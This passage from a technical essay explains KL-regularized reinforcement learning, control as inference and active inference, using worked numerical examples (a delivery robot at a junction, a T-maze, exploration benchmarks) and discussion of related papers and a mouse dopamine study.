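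The KL term breaks these ties. Dymetman's example has five possible outputs. Three pass, with base probabilities of 0.10, 0.22 and 0.18, and two fail, with 0.25 each. Dividing the passing probabilities by their total of 0.5 gives 0.20, 0.44 and 0.36, which is the base policy restricted to valid outputs. The KL divergence of this restricted policy from the base policy is −log 0.5, or 0.69 nats. Any other policy that always passes has a larger divergence from the base policy, and the difference is exactly its divergence from the restricted policy.

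For small positive β, the optimum is almost the same as the restricted policy. Its pass rate is

pass rate = q exp(1/β) / (1 − q + q exp(1/β))

where q is the base policy's own pass rate, here 0.5. That comes to 73% at β = 1, as with Todorov's coin, and 99.3% at β = 0.2. The passing outputs keep their original proportions throughout. Nicolicioiu, Pezeshki and Courville (2026), in *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity*, stress the same property. If one correct answer is three times as likely as another before training, it is still three times as likely at the optimum.

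As β shrinks to zero, the optimal policy approaches the restricted policy. At β = 0 exactly, the objective again gives the same value to every policy that always passes, so the restricted policy is not the unique optimum.

The β needed to reach a given pass rate also depends on the base policy. To reach 90%, a base policy that passes half the time needs a β of about 0.45, one that passes 10% of the time needs about 0.23, and one that already passes 90% of the time needs no reward. Dymetman therefore recommends choosing a target pass rate and working out β from it, which requires an estimate of the base policy's pass rate, q.

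### Why not aim at the limit directly?

Even if the restricted base policy is the ideal, dropping β and training the model to minimise KL(π ‖ restricted policy) fails, because the divergence is infinite whenever π gives any probability to an output that the restricted policy rules out. Standard language models give every sequence some probability, however small. The loss would therefore be infinite both for a model that fails once in a million tries and for one that fails half the time, so training could not favour the better one.

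Even the optimum for β = 0.1, which fails about once in 22,000 tries, is infinitely far from the restricted policy by this measure. The swapped divergence, KL(restricted policy ‖ π), is finite, and is below 0.0001 nats for the same optimum. Several researchers have trained models to minimise the swapped divergence, which requires samples from the restricted policy or a good approximation to it.

A separate change is to swap the order of the two policies in the original KL penalty. *Toward Plasticity-Preserving KL Regularization for Capability Retention in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) derives the optimal pass rate for both orders. With q = 0.5 and β = 0.1, the usual penalty leaves a failure rate of 0.005%, while KL(π₀ ‖ π) leaves 4.8%. The swapped penalty becomes infinite if the model gives zero probability to any output the base policy could produce, including wrong answers.

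### Policies that cannot reach the optimum

A real network may be unable to represent the optimal policy, in which case the ranking of the other policies matters. Dymetman compares four policies for the five-output example. The scores in the last two columns of this table follow from the probabilities in the paper.

| Policy | Pass rate | Distance from the restricted policy | J at β = 0.1 | J at β = 0.01 |
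|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base policy restricted to valid outputs | 100% | 0 | 0.931 | 0.993 |
| The same, with 7% of its probability moved to failures | 93% | 0.07 | 0.886 | 0.926 |
| 88% on the third output | 98% | 0.54 | 0.858 | 0.968 |
| First output only | 100% | 0.80 | 0.770 | 0.977 |

The distance is half the sum of the absolute differences in probability. The restricted policy scores highest at both values of β. If the network cannot represent that policy, the ranking of the other three reverses as β falls, because even a small advantage in pass rate outweighs any finite difference in KL divergence once β is small enough. At β = 0.1, the best of the three is a near copy of the restricted policy with a few failures. At β = 0.01, the best is a policy that always gives the same answer.

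Dymetman shows the effect in a toy model that generates sequences of three symbols, each 0, 1 or 2. A sequence passes if its last symbol matches its first, so 9 of the 27 possible sequences pass, and the base policy passes about 35% of the time. The trained policy chooses the last symbol based only on the middle one. At β = 0.2, it puts 97% of its probability on 000, 111 and 222. At β = 0.1, it puts 97% on 000 alone.

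The restriction explains why so few sequences remained. A policy that does not retain the first symbol can pass every time only if the middle symbol determines the first. That allows one passing sequence for each middle symbol, or three in all.

The further drop from three sequences to one happened because the training procedure got stuck before finding a better policy. Spreading the probability over all three sequences, in proportion to the base policy, could pass just as often and would stay closer to the base policy, so it would score higher at any positive β. Dymetman reports a related problem in a version without the restriction. Training also collapsed at small β when it started from the base policy, but much less when it started from the solution for a moderate β.

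The toy policy class contains less concentrated alternatives, but the one with the smallest swapped divergence passes only 39% of the time, barely more than the base policy. Dymetman considers the collapsed policy much worse than this alternative because it is further from the restricted policy. A developer who needs one correct answer per question would probably disagree. Language models trained on verifiable rewards also tend to lose variety, but an example with 27 sequences cannot show how much of that loss has the same cause.

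### The Bayesian reading

Bayes' rule multiplies a prior probability by the likelihood of the evidence and rescales the result. The reward-weighted distribution has the same form, with the base policy as the prior and exp(r / β) as the likelihood. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, argue that the tuning of language models is better understood this way. On their account, the evidence is the assumption that the model's output is optimal according to the reward.

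Suppose an inspector at the junction approves all the drivers' trips along B, but only 37% of those along A or C, chosen at random. This figure is exp(1 − 2), because the reward for A or C is 1 less than for B. The proportions of approved trips along A, B and C are then 0.396, 0.538 and 0.066, which is the optimum for β = 1. If two such inspectors, deciding independently, must both approve a trip, the result is the optimum for β = 0.5.

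This reading is only an analogy, however, because nobody has inspected any trips. *Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference* (2018) explicitly adds a yes-or-no variable for whether a step is "optimal" and chooses to give it probability exp(r). That can only be a probability if no reward is above zero, but subtracting a constant from every reward fixes this without changing the optimum. The robot learns nothing about parcels, customers or drivers by supposing that its trip was approved. The company also picks β, which sets the strength of this supposed evidence, whereas the strength of real evidence depends on how the data arose.

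Korbak and colleagues concede that their view gives little guidance on such settings. It also does not explain why, in experiments by Bai and colleagues, expected reward rose roughly linearly with the square root of the KL divergence during training.

They also argue that the method succeeds more because it stays close to a target distribution than because it maximises reward. Without the KL term, the optimal policy puts all its probability on the highest-scoring text, even if the reward is perfect. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) agrees that maximising expected reward causes the collapse, but treats the KL term as a correction that needs careful tuning. It proposes dividing each outcome's reward by the policy's probability of producing that outcome, so that probabilities become proportional to rewards. Without a KL term, that would give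 25/50/25 at the junction.

Whether collapse is a fault depends on the task. A company that cares only about payments should want its robot to take B every time. A chatbot that answered every request for a story with the same story would be much less useful, even if the story was excellent.

More practically, the Bayesian reading separates the choice of target from the method of reaching it. A model can go wrong because the reward-weighted distribution was the wrong target, or because training never got close to it. The robot can also sample from the same target without any training, by drawing a route from the base policy, applying the inspector's rule and drawing again after each rejection. It would discard 44% of its draws with β = 1 and 61% with β = 0.5.

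## Choosing a sequence of actions by probabilistic inference

The inspector at the junction judged each trip by its route's mean payment. On a round with many junctions, nobody has a list of mean returns for every sequence of turns. Judging each completed round by what it earned avoids the need for that list and barely changes the formula, but it makes the robot take route C far too often.

### From one choice to a whole episode

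A trajectory, τ, is the full record of an episode: s₀, a₀, s₁, a₁ and so on up to the last step. If the robot samples its actions from the base policy, the probability of a trajectory is

p₀(τ) = p(s₀) × Π π₀(aₜ | sₜ) × Π p(sₜ₊₁ | sₜ, aₜ)

where Π means a product over the steps. The factors p(sₜ₊₁ | sₜ, aₜ), known as the dynamics, come from the world model. The objective from the single choice now adds up over the episode:

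J(π) = average of Σ [r(sₜ, aₜ) − β log (π(aₜ | sₜ) / π₀(aₜ | sₜ))]

The average is over episodes in which the robot follows π. Since later penalties count too, the best policy tends to avoid places where the robot would have to drive very unusually to get a good reward.

Control as inference is a way of solving such problems with the tools of probability theory. Sergey Levine's tutorial *Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference* attaches its yes-or-no "optimality" variable, Oₜ, to every step of the episode. With a temperature, the probability that Oₜ = 1 is exp(r(sₜ, aₜ) / β). The planner then supposes that every step was optimal, and Bayes' rule gives

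p(τ | all Oₜ = 1) ∝ p₀(τ) × exp(Σ r(sₜ, aₜ) / β)

This is the reward-weighted distribution again, over trajectories instead of single actions.

The construction predates Levine's tutorial. Levine credits Attias with using an inference algorithm for planning in 2003, and Toussaint with adapting an approximate inference algorithm in 2009. In *Approximate Inference and Stochastic Optimal Control*, Rawlik, Toussaint and Vijayakumar (2010) used the same device, which they called "task variables". They cite a report that traces the idea of replacing costs with a yes-or-no variable to work from the 1940s.

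### Working backwards

To get a policy from the posterior, the planner starts at the last step and works back. Let m(s) be the probability that all remaining steps are optimal if the robot is in situation s and follows the base policy. Let m(s, a) be the same probability when the robot takes action a first. Then

m(s, a) = exp(r(s, a) / β) × Σ p(s′ | s, a) m(s′)

m(s) = Σ π₀(a | s) m(s, a)

The first sum runs over the possible next situations s′, and m(s′) equals 1 once the episode is over. By Bayes' rule, the posterior probability of an action is π₀(a | s) × m(s, a) / m(s).

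Logarithms turn these probabilities into quantities on the scale of reward. With V(s) = β log m(s) and Q(s, a) = β log m(s, a),

V(s) = β log Σ π₀(a | s) exp(V-weight), where the V-weight is Q(s, a) / β

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + β log Σ p(s′ | s, a) exp(V(s′) / β)

Researchers call V and Q soft values. Each is computed by exponentiating some numbers, averaging the results and taking the logarithm. The soft value lies between the ordinary average and the largest number, and moves towards the largest as β shrinks. That is reasonable in the line for V, because the robot picks its own actions and can favour the good ones. This reason does not apply to the line for Q, where the average is over chance events that the robot does not pick.

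### Planning to be lucky

On route C, the chance event is the payment. With β = 1, the soft value of C is

Q(C) = log (0.2 × e⁵ + 0.8 × e⁰) = log 30.5 = 3.42

although its mean payment is 1. The payments on A and B are certain, so their soft values are simply 1 and 2. The weights are 0.6 × 2.72 = 1.63 for A, 0.3 × 7.39 = 2.22 for B and 0.1 × 30.5 = 3.05 for C. Dividing by their sum, 6.90, gives probabilities of 0.24, 0.32 and 0.44. A robot that follows this policy earns 1.32 per trip, barely more than the 1.3 it would get by copying the drivers.

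Selecting trips by what they paid makes route C look more reliable than it is. Suppose the inspector approves every trip that paid 5, and approves the others with probability exp(payment − 5). Out of 1,000 recorded trips, about 46 are approved: 11 along A, 15 along B and 20 along C that paid 5. Of the 80 trips along C that paid nothing, the inspector approves fewer than one on average, so about 97% of the approved trips along C paid 5. Under the posterior, route C therefore pays 5 about 97% of the time instead of the true 20%, and the robot's expected earnings are 3.03 per trip.

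Lowering β makes the robot worse at earning money, although it should have the opposite effect. The last column shows the previous section's policy, which uses mean payments.

| β | Share of C under the exact posterior | Mean payment under the exact posterior | Mean payment when C counts as worth 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.10 | 1.32 | 1.32 |
| 2 | 0.15 | 1.38 | 1.41 |
| 1 | 0.44 | 1.32 | 1.54 |
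| 0.5 | 0.95 | 1.04 | 1.76 |
| 0.25 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.96 |

For large β, the soft value exceeds the mean payment by only about the variance of the payment divided by 2β. As β approaches zero, the soft value approaches the best possible payment, however improbable, and the robot takes C every time.

Bad outcomes have little effect on the soft value. If the unlucky 80% of trips along C ended in a crash that cost 100, the mean payment for C would be −79, but its soft value at β = 1 would only fall from 3.42 to 3.39. The robot would still take C on 44% of trips and lose about 33 per trip on average. Levine warns of "disastrously bad outcomes" from such policies, and explains that the planner plans as if it had some control over the dynamics.

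Bayes' rule correctly gives route C the best chance of approval, at 21% against 5% for B and 2% for A. But approval depends on the exponential of the payment, so one payment of 5 counts for more than many payments of 2, while the company wants the highest average payment. This mismatch would disappear if the company cared only about a real pass-or-fail result, such as whether the parcel arrived. *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement* (2026) separates conditioning on that kind of success from the exponential weighting used here. When a user asks a sequence model for a high return, the model can also choose actions that earned high returns only by luck.

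### Holding the dynamics fixed

The repair is to let the planner change the robot's actions but not the chance events. Variational inference, a standard method for approximating a posterior, picks the closest member of some chosen family of distributions. Here the family consists of the trajectory distributions that a policy can actually produce:

q(τ) = p(s₀) × Π π(aₜ | sₜ) × Π p(sₜ₊₁ | sₜ, aₜ)

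The dynamics in q are the true ones, and only π is free. In the divergence of q from the posterior, the dynamics appear in both distributions and cancel, which leaves

β KL(q ‖ posterior) = β log Z − J(π)

Z is the sum of p₀(τ) exp(Σ r / β) over all trajectories and does not depend on π. Finding the closest q therefore means maximising J, as it did for a single choice.

At the last step, this is the one-step problem from the previous section, with V as the best achievable score. At the step before, an action earns its own reward plus the average of V over the situations it may lead to. The same argument applies at every earlier step, so the recursion becomes

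Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + Σ p(s′ | s, a) V(s′)

V(s) = β log Σ π₀(a | s) exp(Q(s, a) / β)

An ordinary mean over next situations replaces the logarithm of a mean exponential, and the line for V is unchanged. Route C is now worth 1, so the policy is again the one that the previous section derived from mean payments.

The correction also affects earlier choices. Suppose that before reaching the junction, the robot can take a different job that gives a reward of exactly 1.5, and that the drivers took it half the time. With β = 1, the junction is worth 1.93 under exact conditioning, so the robot drives on to it 61% of the time. With the dynamics held fixed, the junction is worth 1.42 and the robot drives on 48% of the time. In a long episode, an overestimate at one chance event can distort every decision before it.

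At the junction, the repaired policy remains 0.52 nats from the exact posterior, and no policy can get closer. *Reinforcement Learning, Optimal Control, and Bayesian Filtering in Data Assimilation* (2026) criticises the literature for often merging the problem of choosing among all distributions over trajectories with that of choosing among those a policy can produce. Variational inference is also not enough by itself. *What Information Buys in Active Inference* (2026) points out that a common approximation, which treats the factors as independent and leaves the dynamics free, still tilts the dynamics towards high-value next situations.

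The repaired robot still takes A or C on 46% of trips because of the KL penalty. Rawlik and colleagues reduce the penalty's influence by repeatedly using the new policy as the base policy and solving the problem again. At the junction with β = 1, the robot takes B on 76% of trips after the second round and 96% after the fourth. They prove that the expected cost never rises from one round to the next. In the general case, they only conjecture that the policy converges to an optimal one.

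### When exact conditioning gives the right policy

If each action can lead to only one next situation, the mean and the logarithm of the mean exponential are equal, and the inference cannot assume a lucky outcome. *Multimodal MPC via Bayesian Set Optimization for Dynamic Manipulation* (2026), on robots that handle flexible objects such as ropes, uses the optimality variable in this setting. In its model, the starting state and the motor commands fully determine the motion and its cost. The two quantities are therefore equal within the model, but a real rope may be less predictable.

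Exact conditioning is also correct in the linearly solvable problems of Todorov and Kappen and colleagues, even though the undisturbed system moves at random. The controller there sets the probabilities of the next states directly, so it can bring about every shift in probability that the posterior contains. Writing z(s) for exp(V(s) / β) and p₀ for the random drift, and letting the reward depend only on the state, the recursion becomes

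z(s) = exp(r(s) / β) × Σ p₀(s′ | s) z(s′)

This equation is linear in z, so a computer can solve it without comparing actions, whereas the usual equation for optimal values contains a maximum over actions at every step. The 0.24/0.32/0.44 policy would be optimal at the junction if the company could also pay to make C's customers more generous, at 1 per nat. It would then actually earn 3.03 per trip, at a cost of 1.10.

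Kappen and colleagues tested the method on a hunting game. Two hunters on a five-by-five grid had four moves to reach either a hare, worth 2 to a single hunter, or a stag, worth 10 if both reached it. The base policy was a random walk. The hunters each went for a hare at a temperature of 10, but met at the stag at 0.1. Ten hunters on 400 squares have about 10²⁶ joint positions, too many for exact calculation. An off-the-shelf approximate inference algorithm still produced sensible plans with the same pattern, although it sometimes failed to converge at very low temperatures. Being able to use such algorithms is a large part of the appeal of control as inference.

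Few machines give their controller this much freedom. *Constrained stochastic optimal control with learned importance sampling* explains that the condition for continuous systems is a low penalty on control in the directions where the noise is strong. Rawlik and colleagues object that this condition is not enough when the controller acts at separate moments. Suppose a cart's next position equals the commanded position plus noise with a variance of 1, and the penalty is half the squared distance from zero. The exact posterior for the position has a variance of one half. A command can move the centre of the distribution but cannot reduce the noise, so no policy produces that posterior. The original path-integral theory avoids the objection by working in continuous time, where the controller can correct each disturbance as it happens.

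### Not knowing what an action pays

So far, we have assumed that the robot knows the odds on route C. Often it must learn them, and then an action can also provide information. O'Donoghue, Osband and Ionescu (2020) argue in *Making Sense of Reinforcement Learning and Probabilistic Inference* that control as inference does not account for this use of actions, even when the dynamics are held fixed.

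Their simplest example has N actions. Action 1 always gives a reward of 1. Action 2 gives either 2 every time or −2 every time, with equal probability, and the agent does not know which. All the others give 0.999. Over a long run, the best plan is to try action 2 once to learn its reward. The regret, meaning the shortfall from an agent that knew that reward from the start, is 0 if action 2 gives 2 and 3 if it gives −2, so the average regret is 1.5.

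Soft Q-learning, a common algorithm based on the repaired recursion, usually takes a uniform base policy and uses only the estimated mean reward. For action 2 this mean is 0, lower than for any other action. With 100 actions and a temperature of β = 0.1, the algorithm would try action 2 about once in 2.2 million choices. It does best at a very high temperature, where it chooses almost at random, and even then its regret grows in proportion to N.

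Thompson sampling, a method from 1933, has an average regret of 2. It draws one possible world according to the current probabilities and acts as if that world were real, so it tries action 2 half the time until it has identified which world is real.

The remedy that O'Donoghue and colleagues propose, K-learning, stays closer to control as inference. It applies the logarithm of a mean exponential to the agent's uncertainty about what an action is worth. For action 2 at β = 0.1, this gives

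0.1 × log (0.5 × e²⁰ + 0.5 × e⁻²⁰) = 1.93

which is well above 1, and the agent picks action 2 with probability 99%. The regret of K-learning in this problem is at most 2.2.

The same formula misled the robot about route C, but here its optimism is useful because it concerns a fixed fact. One try reveals action 2's reward, whereas each trip along C is a fresh draw, so repeating the trip won't make the next customer give more. The practical version of K-learning treats these two kinds of uncertainty separately. It takes an ordinary mean over next situations and adds a bonus of σ² / (2βn) to the reward, where n is the number of times the agent has tried the action in that situation and σ is a constant. After many trips along C, the bonus would shrink and leave a value close to 1.

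A test called DeepSea requires exploration over many steps. The agent starts at the top left of an N-by-N grid and drops one row per move, going left or right. Each move to the right carries a small penalty, and the only positive reward is at the bottom right, so the agent must go right every time to reach it. When N is 20, random moves would find the reward about once in a million episodes. In the experiments, K-learning and Thompson sampling worked on large grids, but soft Q-learning did not. This was true both with tables of values and with small neural networks.

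O'Donoghue and colleagues chose these problems to expose the weakness, and they acknowledge that algorithms like soft Q-learning perform extremely well where exploration is not the main difficulty. They also leave open how well K-learning would work in large, complex tasks, where a network's uncertainty is hard to estimate. Another approach, active inference, gives information a value of its own. Millidge, Seth and colleagues (2020) note in *On the Relationship of Active Inference and Control as Inference* that control as inference explores only by varying its actions at random, whereas active inference scores plans by their expected free energy, which favours informative observations.

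## Active inference: preferences written as predictions

Active inference is a theory of perception and action in which an agent predicts the outcomes it prefers and acts to make those predictions come true. It grew out of the free energy principle, the neuroscientist Karl Friston's wider proposal that living things persist by keeping their sensations unsurprising. The early paper *Reinforcement Learning or Active Inference?* (Friston, Daunizeau and Kiebel, 2009) argues that an agent avoids surprises by seeking out what it expects.

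In active inference, the agent needs no separate reward. In *Spike-based Belief Propagation in Nonlinear Dynamical Systems*, Adamiat, Wang and colleagues (2026) use this idea to drive a simulated car up a hill. They write the goal into the generative model as a preferred future observation, and state that the method requires no explicit reward function.

### From free energy to expected free energy

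The surprise of an observation o is −log p(o), which is the log loss under another name. Computing it exactly can be very expensive, because it means adding up every hidden situation s that could have produced o. Variational free energy is an upper limit on surprise that is easier to compute:

F = Σ q(s) [log q(s) − log p(o, s)] = −log p(o) + KL(q(s) ‖ p(s | o))

Here q(s) is the agent's current belief about the hidden situation. Suppose food is equally likely to be on the left or the right, and a light turns red 90% of the time when the food is on the left and 10% of the time when it is on the right. The light turns red, which has a surprise of 0.69 nats. If the agent still believes the odds are 50/50, its free energy is 1.20 nats. Updating to the correct belief, 90% left and 10% right, lowers the free energy to 0.69 nats, the minimum that perception can reach. To lower it further, the agent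 has to act to get a different observation.

A planner does not yet know its future observations, so it averages over the ones it predicts. The usual score for a plan is its expected free energy, or EFE, and a lower score is better:

EFE = −(expected log preference) − (expected information gain)

expected log preference = Σ q(o) log p̃(o)

expected information gain = Σ q(o) KL(q(s | o) ‖ q(s))

Every q is a prediction under the plan. The distribution p̃(o) gives high probability to observations that the agent prefers, so the first term favours plans that are likely to lead to them. The second term measures how much the agent expects its observations to change its beliefs. An observation that is equally likely in every hidden state adds nothing to this term.

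### A T-maze by hand

A standard test is a T-shaped maze with food in one of its two arms. The agent starts in the centre and has two moves. A cue elsewhere in the maze shows which arm holds the food, and the agent cannot leave an arm after entering it. In *Learning Generative Models for Active Inference using Tensor Networks*, Wauthier, Vanhecke and colleagues (2022) give the three outcomes preference scores of 3 for a win, 0 for nothing and −3 for a loss. Exponentiating these scores and rescaling them to sum to 1 gives preferred probabilities of 95.0%, 4.7% and 0.2%. Their logarithms are −0.05, −3.05 and −6.05.

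We assume that the cue is always right, and that an agent in an arm gets the same outcome again if it has a move remaining. The last column treats the preference scores as ordinary rewards.

| Plan | Expected log preference | Information gain | EFE | Expected return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cue, then the arm it indicates | −3.10 | 0.69 | 2.41 | 3 |
| Cue, then left regardless | −6.10 | 0.69 | 5.41 | 0 |
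| Straight to the left arm | −6.10 | 0.69 | 5.41 | 0 |
| Wait, then left | −6.10 | 0.69 | 5.41 | 0 |
| Stay in the centre | −6.10 | 0 | 6.10 | 0 |

The cue plan gives no food at the first step (−3.05) and certain food at the second (−0.05). Going straight to an arm gives a win or a loss with equal probability, which averages −3.05 at each step. Both plans reveal which arm holds the food, so both gain log 2, or 0.69 nats, of information. The cue plan therefore scores 3 nats higher only because it leads to food more reliably.

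A pure reward maximiser with the same two moves therefore also visits the cue. It doesn't need to value information for its own sake, as long as it can plan to make its second move depend on what it sees. *Sophisticated Policies from Epistemic Priors* (2026) points out that standard expected free energy doesn't allow such plans, because it scores fixed sequences of actions. Without the first row of the table, the reward maximiser is indifferent between all the plans, and the active inference agent rules out only staying in the centre. Wauthier and colleagues used a recursive version of expected free energy called sophisticated inference, which does allow such plans, and their agent went to the cue first.

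The two agents can act differently when information is useless. Suppose both already know that the food is on the left, and the cue reports a coin toss that affects nothing. An agent that reads the cue gives up one step of food and gains 0.69 nats of information. With the scores above, food is worth 3 nats more than nothing, so the active inference agent goes straight to the food. If food were worth only 0.5 nats more, it would read the cue first. A reward maximiser would go straight to the food in both cases.

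### Where the preferences go, and where the curiosity comes from

Control as inference encodes value in an added variable that indicates whether a step was optimal. Active inference instead biases the agent's prior over observations. Millidge and colleagues show that this choice accounts for the difference in exploration between the two methods. If active inference puts the preferences in the likelihood p(o | s) instead of the prior, its objective matches that of control as inference for a fully observed task, and the information gain term disappears.

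They also note as a drawback that active inference uses a model biased towards predicting that the agent will get what it wants, whereas control as inference keeps an unbiased model of the world alongside the agent's goals. An agent that relied on the biased model for perception would be prone to the wishful thinking that Byrnes's tie-breaking account is meant to avoid.

Supporters often present the information term as an advantage over exploration bonuses that engineers add by hand, because it seems to follow from minimising free energy. Millidge, Tschantz and Buckley (2020), in *Whence the Expected Free Energy?*, dispute this. They define a "free energy of the future" by carrying the ordinary formula forward, and compare it with the expected free energy:

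free energy of the future = average of [log q(s | o) − log p̃(o, s)]

expected free energy = average of [log q(s) − log p̃(o, s)]

The first uses the belief after the observation and the second uses the belief before it. The average difference between them is exactly the expected information gain, so

expected free energy = free energy of the future − expected information gain

They conclude that the reward for exploring is built in. They also argue that the free energy of the future discourages exploration, but this depends on where the preferences are placed. It penalises information gain if the preferences are in the likelihood. If they are in the prior over observations and inference is exact, it reduces to the negative expected log preference, which neither rewards nor penalises information gain. In the T-maze, this version would score the cue plan at 3.10 and all the others at 6.10.

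Millidge, Tschantz and Buckley propose starting instead from the KL divergence of the predicted future from the desired one. This objective keeps the information gain and uses two generative models, an accurate one for predicting and a biased copy to represent the goals. It also favours situations whose observations are hard to predict, which may be a drawback because a robot could be drawn to a television showing static.

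*Expected Free Energy-based Planning as Variational Inference* (2026) acknowledges that existing methods mostly rely on specially built search procedures to choose a plan, even though this should also be ordinary inference if all behaviour comes from minimising variational free energy.

### The dark room

If organisms minimise surprise, they should apparently find a dark, empty room and stay there. *Active Inference. The Free Energy Principle in Mind, Brain, and Behavior* quotes the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith, who concludes from this that perception and action must have some purpose besides reducing surprise.

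The usual reply to the dark-room objection is that surprise depends on the agent's model. *Exploration, novelty, surprise, and free energy minimization* distinguishes the entropy of an agent's states, H[S], from their average surprise under a particular model m, written H[S | m]. Evolution has given animals prior beliefs that they will not be starved or dehydrated, and experience adds others. A person with such beliefs would find long confinement in a dark room very surprising. *Free-energy minimization in joint agent-environment systems* adds that a bat might not find it surprising.

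The centre of the T-maze is like a dark room. An agent that stays there can predict with certainty that nothing will happen, so its surprise under an accurate forecast is zero. Under the preferences p̃, the same observation has a surprise of 3.05 nats per step, or 6.10 over the two moves, compared with 3.10 for the plan that follows the cue. The reply therefore works, but only because surprise is measured against p̃ instead of the forecast.

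It also doesn't determine what any given agent will do. *The Universal Optimism of the Self-Evidencing Mind* criticises a later version of the reply, in which agents leave the room because they are optimistic about finding information and useful things outside. An agent that characteristically lives in the dark would enter the room with the same "optimism".

### Is this a reward under another name?

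For the preference term, the answer is yes. A reward r(o) and a temperature β define a preference distribution, and the conversion also runs backwards:

log p̃(o) = r(o) / β − log Z

The constant log Z is the same for every plan of a given length, so it cannot affect the choice between them. The expected log preferences in the T-maze table are therefore the expected returns minus 6.10. *Complex behavior from intrinsic motivation to occupy action-state path space* (2022) shows that, in long-run planning where each action has only one possible result, renaming log preference as reward turns the recursive form of active inference into the standard equation for optimal values.

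As with the tolls at the junction, swapping the win and loss scores would send the agent to the arm without food but leave every forecast about the maze unchanged.

The preferences also differ from ordinary predictions in how they respond to evidence. The agent "expects" food with 95% probability at every step, yet it correctly forecasts that its first step to the cue will bring none. If p̃ were a forecast, the agent would soon correct it from experience, and an agent raised in a dark room would come to prefer dark rooms. To keep wanting food through a long famine, the agent must not revise p̃ to match what it observes, just as it would not revise a reward function.

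Defenders can still point to two differences. First, they claim that an organism's preferences come from its evolved way of life and not from an outside designer, although biologists can say the same about rewards. Second, expected free energy includes an information term. *Active inference and artificial reasoning* (2025) stresses that plans are scored on beliefs about situations, and that the mapping from observations to expected free energy changes as the agent learns. A reward attached to situations alone cannot reproduce this. The active inference agent is therefore best described as maximising a reward plus an information bonus, both measured in nats.

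*Reward Maximisation through Discrete Active Inference* (Da Costa, Sajid and colleagues, 2020) works out when the bonus stops mattering. It sets the preferences to the exponential of the reward and lets the temperature fall to zero, so that any difference in expected reward outweighs everything else. If the agent also knows the dynamics and infers its situation exactly, the standard scheme chooses optimally when planning one step ahead, but not generally when planning further. It judges an action by all the sequences that could follow, including ones the agent would never choose once it saw where it was. Sophisticated inference considers only the later actions that would then be best, and it is optimal over any finite number of steps. When several plans earn the same reward, it picks the one with the most varied future situations, which Da Costa and colleagues describe as keeping options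 open.

The delivery robot's junction shows why the low temperature is necessary. When the agent observes its situation directly, minimising expected free energy means maximising the expected reward plus β times the entropy of the outcome. If the outcome is the payment, routes A, B and C score 1, 2 and 1.5 at β = 1, with 0.5 of C's score coming from the entropy of its gamble (0.5 nats). Above a β of about 2, the robot prefers C to B, although C pays half as much on average. Exact conditioning also took route C too often, but it did so when β was small.

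### Agents that have to learn the maze

The T-maze agent knew what the cue meant. The information bonus is more clearly useful to an agent that does not yet know how its world works, because such an agent cannot easily calculate what a piece of information will be worth. *Planning with Expected Free Energy in Learned World Models* (Nuijten and de Vries, 2026) tested the bonus on four simulated control tasks in which the reward changes only near the goal. The agent learned a neural world model from scratch and planned by adjusting its actions to lower the expected free energy. The information term measures how much the agent would learn about the weights in the last layer of its networks by following a plan. Random noise in the dynamics does not increase the bonus, because the model assumes the same amount of noise everywhere.

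The table shows the share of time spent in the goal region during the tenth episode, averaged over ten runs. PETS is an established planner that uses several neural networks as its world model. Nuijten and de Vries gave it an exploration bonus, with the weight that worked best for each task.

| Task | With information gain | Without it | PETS with tuned bonus | Random actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
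| Swing a pendulum upright | 75% | 0% | 27% | 3% |
| Drive a weak car up a hill | 38% | 0% | 33% | 32% |
| Swing up a two-part arm | 21% | 0% | 13% | 3% |
| Balance a pole on a cart | 89% | 89% | 42% | 5% |

Without the information term, the agent could not distinguish between plans when the goal lay beyond its planning horizon, so it stayed near the start. On the cart, random movements often swing the light pole upright, so the agent found the goal without trying to explore. The car result is weak evidence, because random actions did almost as well as the full agent. Nuijten and de Vries also changed their measure of success after the runs, though they report that the original measure leads to mostly the same conclusions.

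They describe the agent as having no exploration weight, but state that the scale of the preferences acts as one. Dividing the reward by a number τ gives the same best plan as multiplying the information gain by τ. One scale worked for all four tasks, and on the three tasks where they varied it, the agent still succeeded in every run at a tenth of that scale. They expect the right scale to change in larger problems, where the information gains grow and the preferences do not. They also gave the agent its reward function, so it only had to learn how to reach the goal.

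Some versions of active inference hold that animals have no direct record of their motor commands and must infer what they did from what they sensed. *Active inference for action-unaware agents* (2025) compares ten agents that must infer their past actions with ten that remember them, in a four-step T-maze without a cue. Neither group knew at first what each action did. The agents that remembered their actions all reached the goal from episode 33 onwards, apart from a few lapses. The others did so from episode 36, with somewhat more mistakes overall.

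The gap is small partly because each action in the maze has one fixed result and the agent always sees its position, so its path gives strong evidence of its actions. In a noisier world, several actions could explain the same observations.

### Do brains keep action prediction and reward apart?

A brain signal that tracks only preferences or only predictions would be unexpected if the two were one thing in the brain. *Dopaminergic action prediction errors serve as a value-free teaching signal* (Greenstreet, Martinez Vergara and colleagues, 2025) reports evidence of such a signal in mice. The mice heard a burst of tones and went to a port on the left or right, depending on whether the tones were mostly low or high. The researchers measured dopamine in two parts of the striatum, a deep brain structure involved in learning and choosing actions.

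Dopamine in the ventral striatum followed the reward prediction error, the difference between the reward received and the reward expected. Dopamine in the tail of the striatum rose with movement, and this response shrank as the mice learned which movement went with which sound. It grew again when white noise replaced a familiar sound, which made the same movement harder to predict. Rewards that were larger or smaller than expected did not significantly change it. Greenstreet and colleagues interpret this response as an action prediction error, the gap between what the animal did and what it was likely to do.

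The signal also affects learning. Mice without the dopamine neurons that supply the tail learned more slowly and reached a lower peak performance. Artificially stimulating dopamine there made mice more likely to repeat the movement they had made in response to a sound, while stimulation in the ventral striatum had no significant effect of this kind. The groups were small, often fewer than ten mice, but the results from the recordings and the interventions are consistent with each other.

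A learner needs an action prediction error to acquire a base policy. This error strengthens whatever the animal usually does, whether or not the action is a good one. In the researchers' simulations, this signal alone was not enough to learn the task, but alongside reward prediction errors it helped stabilise correct responses. This is hard to explain with a theory that has only one kind of prediction error. It is less of a problem for active inference as a description of behaviour, since a brain could compute habits and preferences in different places and still choose plans by their expected free energy.

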